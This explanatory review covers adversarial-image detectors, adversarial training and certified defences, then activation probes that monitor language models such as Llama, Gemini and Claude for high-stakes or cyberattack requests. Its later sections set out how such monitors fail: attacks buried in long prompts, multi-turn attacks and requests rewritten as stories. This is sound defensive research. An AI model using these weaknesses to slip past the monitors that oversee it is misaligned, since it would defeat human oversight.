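The theorem therefore doesn't rule out practical detectors. A fast detector could work against perturbations up to 8/255 even if nobody can build a fast classifier that works up to 4/255. The theorem also covers only detectors that withstand every perturbation within the limit, so a detector that only stops attackers who don't know about it, or who have few attempts, doesn't imply a robust classifier.

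Tramèr doubts strong detection claims because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classification can require more training data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained to resist attacks can classify every training image correctly under attack and still fail on many new ones, which also suggests a shortage of data. The classifier $g$ needs no more data than the detector did, so its robustness would be surprising.

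*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) complicates this a little. It measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with resources, and found that more computation and better synthetic training images both help. But that computation goes into training, whereas $g$ would take a trained detector as it is and use the computation to search around each new image.

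### Fourteen published detectors

The reduction gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Let $F$ be its false positive rate, $M$ the share of attacks it misses, and $R$ the classifier's error rate on clean images. The share of images on which the whole system is robust is at least

$$1-(F+M+R)$$

This estimate is cautious because it counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two ways. Tramèr calculated it for 14 published detectors, except where the designers had reported a robust error rate, which he used instead. He then compared the implied robust accuracy with that of the best known classifier at half the distortion. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with $F=20\%$, $M=19\%$ and $R=5\%$ at an $L_2$ limit of 4.0. That implies a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 56% at a limit of 2.0, where the best known classifier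 reached 10%.

The table shows the comparison for detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best known in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Network invariant checking | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
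| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Network invariant checking | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time, though none of their designers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of the twelve, but three were ahead by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

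Tramèr treated detection rates for particular attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is a stronger claim than some of the designers had made. The comparison is best read as evidence that the designers' attacks were far from the worst case. Sometimes the reported rate could not have held in the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues also tested an MNIST detector at an $L_2$ limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can submit a genuine digit from the other class.

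A detector can pass this check and still be useless. The noise test of Roth and colleagues passed because it implied a robust accuracy of only 66%, below the 79% already possible, but Tramèr and colleagues had evaded it completely the year before.

### Adversarial training

The check relies on having classifiers whose robustness has held up. According to Tramèr, only one defence without a formal guarantee has done so: adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. They train the network's weights $\theta$ on the worst perturbation of each image instead of on the image itself:

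$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S} J\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on each image in a batch, with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

Grosse and colleagues had objected that adversarial training protects only against existing attacks. But if Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD is right, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks and stronger training attacks improved resistance to transferred examples.

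Adversarial training can fail if the attack used to generate its training examples is too weak. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation limit of 12/255, labelled 80% of clean images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. It had learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. Stronger attacks need several gradient computations per image, so robust training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

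Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared robust networks with ordinary networks of identical design. The average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The protection also depends on the limit used in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that each adversarially trained network did best at its own limit and noticeably worse at others.

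Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers in these pairs agreed with people about half the time, which the design almost guarantees, since one of the two must be wrong about each image. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with a participant 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

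### The best robust accuracy so far

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. It is a stricter test than PGD alone. In the study of catastrophic overfitting, one network scored 51% against 50 steps of PGD but 42% against AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy under an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. In April 2026 the top entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It came from the 2024 scaling study, whose network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

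Another entry, MeanSparse, takes that network and suppresses small variations in its activations. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 75.28%, which *VanillaBench* lists as the highest figure. An attack adapted to the suppression step lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the step. The apparent gain seems to have come from making the gradients harder to follow.

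Progress at 8/255 may be near its limit. The scaling study predicts that some attacked images will never be classified correctly, and people also failed to classify many of the images its best network got wrong. In those cases the attack had changed what the picture showed, so it was no longer fair to judge the network by the original label.

The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255. The highest leaderboard figure in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, for MeanSparse applied to a Swin-L transformer. Reznik and colleagues confirmed 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse, on a sample of 1,000 images. Such tests are slow, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, needed 5.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images for the MeanSparse model.

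*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0%, the highest published ImageNet figure found outside the leaderboard. Its method, AdvXL, made it practical to train a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images. Most of the training uses small images and a one-step attack, and a short final stage uses full-sized images and three steps. The network was trained only against $L_\infty$ perturbations, but it also beat the previous best results by about 14 points for $L_2$ attacks and about 13 for $L_1$ attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes AdvXL networks among the robust image encoders it compares.

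### Checking a detector at 8/255

The ImageNet figures at 4/255 make it possible to check a detector at 8/255. Mumcu and Yilmaz's layer regression, with its area under the ROC curve of 0.99 on ImageNet, catches about 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% if its scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Suppose that it protects a classifier with 83% accuracy on clean images, the median that Bunzel found for ordinary networks of the designs used in robust ImageNet models. If the detector did equally well against every attack within 8/255, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 would be at least

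$$1-(0.05+0.05+0.17)=0.73$$

That is slightly above AdvXL's 71.0% and well above the 62% of the best leaderboard model. The leaderboard figure is the fairer comparison for a detector trained on ImageNet alone, because the reduction adds no training data and AdvXL used a billion extra images. A claim of full robustness would therefore deserve suspicion. Mumcu and Yilmaz's own adaptive attack supports that suspicion, since it lowered the area to about 0.80, which under the same assumptions means catching about 32% of attacks. The guaranteed robust accuracy then falls to 10%, well below both existing results.

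Newer classifiers also change some of Tramèr's conclusions. The claimed results for network invariant checking implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255. AdvXL reaches 71.0% at 4/255 and must do at least as well at 1/255, so that claim no longer exceeds what the best known classifier achieves, though AdvXL was trained on far more data. The claimed results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% at 5/255, which no known classifier has reached.

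### Certified defences

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. A certified defence does, by proving for a given image that no perturbation within the limit can change the label. One method uses the Lipschitz constant. If the top class leads the next by $m$ logits, and a perturbation of length 1 can change that lead by at most $L$, then the label is safe from every perturbation with

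$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{L}$$

An ordinary network's bound is too large for this to help. Szegedy and colleagues' figures give a bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, so with a lead of 10 logits the guarantee covers a distance of only about 0.00001. Certified networks therefore need special designs or training to keep the bounds tight, which usually lowers accuracy considerably. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiably robust vision transformer, but it still performs worse than the best certified networks.

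The one certified network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the proven bound. But the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network is 73.71% accurate even under AutoAttack.

A certified classifier also makes the converse of Tramèr's theorem practical. The detector can reject any image for which the proof fails, instead of checking every neighbour. It will reject some images unnecessarily, because a proof can fail even when every neighbour gets the same label.

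Tramèr compared certified classifiers with certified detectors on CIFAR-10 and found almost exactly the relationship the theorems predict. The best classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% for distortions up to 4/255, while a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% for distortions up to 8/255. When both distortion limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. With the methods of the time, letting a certified system reject images roughly doubled the distortion it could withstand, but did not make it robust on more images.

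## Activation probes in later vision and language models

Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to a frozen classifier to catch attacks. At about the same time, other researchers attached even simpler classifiers to networks to study what each layer represents. Most later work on activation probes cites this second line of research.

### Linear probes as a measuring tool

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points at once. A probe on layer $k$ predicts the image's class from that layer's activations $h_k$:

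$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The loss is convex in the probe's weights $W$ and $b$, so its training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

On ImageNet, a probe on the input of ResNet-50 gave the wrong class for 99% of images. The error was 88% after the third of the 16 main blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. Part of this fall comes from the set-up, because Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small. The input probe therefore received only three average colour values, while the last probe received 2,048 numbers.

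Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because the network computes them from the earlier ones. They only make the class easier for a linear probe to detect, so a probe can fail even when the information is present. A probe can also succeed on information the network never learned to extract. In an MNIST network with random, untrained weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% between the input and later layers.

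Alain and Bengio point out that a probe's labels needn't be the network's own classes. A probe trained with the labels "clean" and "adversarial" is a supervised detector of the kind already described, and one trained with labels for harmful and harmless requests can monitor a chatbot.

### Layers that still show the true class

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fitted a linear probe to every layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet to see how far back into the network the effect of an attack reaches. They attacked the network's final output with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack only slightly reduced the accuracy of the probes on most layers, and the probability of the wrong class rose only in the last few layers. Katzir and Elovici had built a detector based on the same pattern in 2018.

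The middle layers are vulnerable when attacked directly. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe on one layer, that probe's accuracy fell to 0%, while probes on distant layers were hardly affected. An attack on the output seems to leave the middle layers intact because it can succeed without changing them.

They suggested using the disagreement between layers as a warning that someone has tampered with the image, but concentrated on a harder goal, which was to combine the layers' predictions into a robust classifier. A plain average of the logits would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. Their method, CrossMax, works as follows:

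1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the third-highest score for each class across the layers, or the median when combining separate networks, and choose the class with the best result.

Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" logits of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 20). The mean logit is 1.7 for "cat" and 7.3 for "dog", so averaging would pick "dog". After the first step the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and the second step leaves them unchanged. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins despite the third predictor's extreme logit for "dog".

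They also trained the network to classify four copies of each picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Without adversarial training, a combination of three such models had a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best models on the leaderboard. Their CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so the 78% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

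In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained models with the released code and attacked them with existing standard methods. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack within 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
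| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence had obscured its gradients because the layer that supplies the third-highest score keeps changing as the attack alters the image, as the nearest neighbours did in the local intrinsic dimensionality detector. The random noise made the gradients even less reliable. Attacking a simpler copy of the defence avoided the problem of the changing layer, and averaging reduced the effect of the noise.

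The first version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness because of an error in the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table gives their new figures.

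Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers with probes, with the attack kept within its limit. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model's wrong labels for two attacked images, a house labeled "road" and a sea labeled "mountain". Some successful attacks may therefore change what a picture shows. Two images are little evidence of how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the wrong class.

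The two groups tested different models, so their results of 14% and 20% don't contradict each other. Both are far below the original 48%. The ensemble's failure doesn't undermine the finding about layers, but that finding applies only to attacks on the output. Neither group tested whether disagreement between layers would reveal an attack that targets several layers.

### A planted direction in CLIP

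CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", so its owner can change the classes without retraining it. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited one of CLIP's layers to respond to attacked images. A backdoor is a hidden rule, usually planted by an attacker, that makes a model react to a chosen trigger. Here the defender plants it, and the trigger is the change that attacks cause in the activations.

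Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their adversarial copies through CLIP and averaged the difference in one layer's activations $h$. They kept the part of this difference that lies in the 256 directions clean images use least, and gave the most weight to the least-used of these. This gave them a trigger direction $t$. They also chose an output direction $y$ that clean images rarely use, starting from the phrase "a white teapot", though other phrases worked equally well. The smallest edit to the weight matrix $W$ that adds $y$ to the layer's response to $t$ is

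$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}$$

The detector's score is the layer's output along $y$. If $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ are the two directions scaled to length 1, the score is

$$p(x) = \hat y^{\top}W'h(x) = \hat y^{\top}W h(x) + \frac{\|y\|}{\|t\|}\,\hat t^{\top}h(x)$$

With the lengths of $y$ and $t$ set to 40 and 5, a shift of 0.5 along the trigger direction adds 4 to the score. The detector flags images that score at least 1.93, and 95% of the clean calibration images scored below that.

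This score is a weighted sum of the activations $h(x)$, which are computed before the edited part of the network and so aren't affected by the edit. A linear probe on the unedited model could therefore produce exactly the same scores. Apart from the backdoor, the detector is a supervised linear probe whose weights come from a formula instead of a training run. Its emphasis on rarely used directions resembles Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel detector.

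The defence then tries to repair flagged images by adding its own perturbation of up to 4/255. Two steps move the image's features away from their starting point, and a third moves them towards those of clean images. The first two steps matter most, since average robust accuracy was only 22.3% without them.

The full method raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% against attacks limited to only 1/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy was 35% on general object datasets, 17% on fine-grained ones such as flowers and cars, 14% on specialised images and 8% on scenes. R-TPT, a competing method that adjusts the text prompts for every image, did better on all but the general datasets, but it took 176 milliseconds per image. The planted probe took under 4 milliseconds for a clean image and 57 for an attacked one.

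Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that penalises scores above the threshold. At the most effective of three penalty weights, it lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack used ten steps and did not take the repair into account, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for each token. A probe on a language model therefore has to turn a varying number of lists into one score.

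McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and tried six ways of combining the tokens. Among the simplest were averaging the scores, taking the highest and using only the last. The probe they selected learns how much weight each token deserves. If $a_1,\dots,a_S$ are the tokens' activations, its score before conversion to a probability is

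$$f = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{e^{\theta_q\cdot a_s}}{\sum_r e^{\theta_q\cdot a_r}}\;\theta_v\cdot a_s$$

The vector $\theta_v$ measures how high the stakes look at a token, and $\theta_q$ determines how much that token counts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the synthetic training data, first creating situations and then writing user messages to fit them. In early attempts, a few words were enough to identify the correct answer, so the researchers removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. They tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. The average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91.

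At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using the probe as a first filter whose alarms trigger a closer check.

The main argument for the probe is that it needs little computation. It uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the large model is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. Probes also work well in combination with monitors. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor checked only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain, performance was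 about the same as when the monitor checked all of them.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably. Individual words could still cause errors. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss a harmful request that followed a harmless one about a holiday itinerary.

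### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detecting these requests is difficult because defenders and students ask many of the same questions as attackers. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

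The training data combined attack requests labelled by security experts, harmless security questions that resemble them, ordinary user traffic and synthetic multi-turn conversations. None of the training prompts was long, but the tests included prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, made by placing a request before, after or among large collections of code. The table compares results on short and long prompts. The "highest-token" probe adds up several learned scores, each taken at the token where it is highest. The "rolling" probe calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

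| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Learned token weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Learned token weights, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest-token probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
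| Rolling probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the attack. If 50 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The rolling probe is a compromise, since a single odd token has less influence on an average over ten tokens.

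Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to test about 2,500 probe designs, and the search also produced designs that use the highest score.

The overall comparison used a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This error was 2.6% for the rolling probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost over 10,000 times as much to run. Combining the two, with Flash checking only the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

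Other changes in the input were harder to handle. The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. These results don't show that probes can withstand attackers who adapt to them.

The Gemini probes use a single layer, while the linear probe described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It was trained on graded scores from a fine-tuned language model instead of yes-or-no labels. The probe was nearly as robust as separate monitoring models, and its errors overlapped less with theirs than two such models' errors did with each other, which makes combining it with one of them worthwhile. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but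 10% if they miss the same ones.

### Signs of tampering and the meaning of a text

A detector of adversarial images is trained to put a photograph of a dog and its adversarial copy in different classes, even though they look the same, because the label depends on what someone did to the picture. The labels for most language-model probes depend instead on what the text means. For example, a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whether or not the user has disguised it.

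Probes for meaning could be more dependable than detectors of tampering, because a language model needs to represent a text's topic to predict how it continues, whereas ordinary training gives an image classifier no reason to represent tampering. Consistent with this, McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on invented messages worked on six quite different datasets, while many image detectors failed when the attack changed. But nobody had written the conversations in those datasets to evade the probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

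The labels are also less certain, because an experimenter knows which images are adversarial but must judge whether a conversation is high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data, and they acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. They also removed ambiguous cases, which made the test easier than real use.

Several lessons from the image work apply to both tasks. A probe can learn an accidental cue in its training data, such as the blank borders of MNIST digits or the word "emergency". A threshold that suits one kind of input can fail on another, as it did for FeatureLens when the attack changed and for the highest-token probe when prompts grew longer. A detector with a large area under the ROC curve can still have a low detection rate at the false-alarm rate a busy service can tolerate. Carlini and Wagner's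 rule that designers should test against an attacker who knows the detector matters just as much for language models, because users can reword a request as often as they like.

These parallels don't show that the language-model work grew out of the image detectors. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both cite Alain and Bengio for linear probes, and neither cites Metzen and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini paper does cite Szegedy and colleagues, and it treats prompts that get past a model's safety training as a form of adversarial example. It also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, an approach it credits to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on fast object detection. Li and Li's cascade for images also came from face detection, so the two cascades probably resemble each other because they share a source.

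The link to earlier image defences is clearer in the vision papers. Wang and colleagues discuss Trapdoor as a forerunner of their method. Trapdoor, a detector from 2020, plants weaknesses in a classifier to attract attacks. Zhang and colleagues group the CrossMax ensemble with the detector of Metzen and colleagues because both use hidden activations, but this grouping is the evaluators' own and is not evidence that one method inspired the other.
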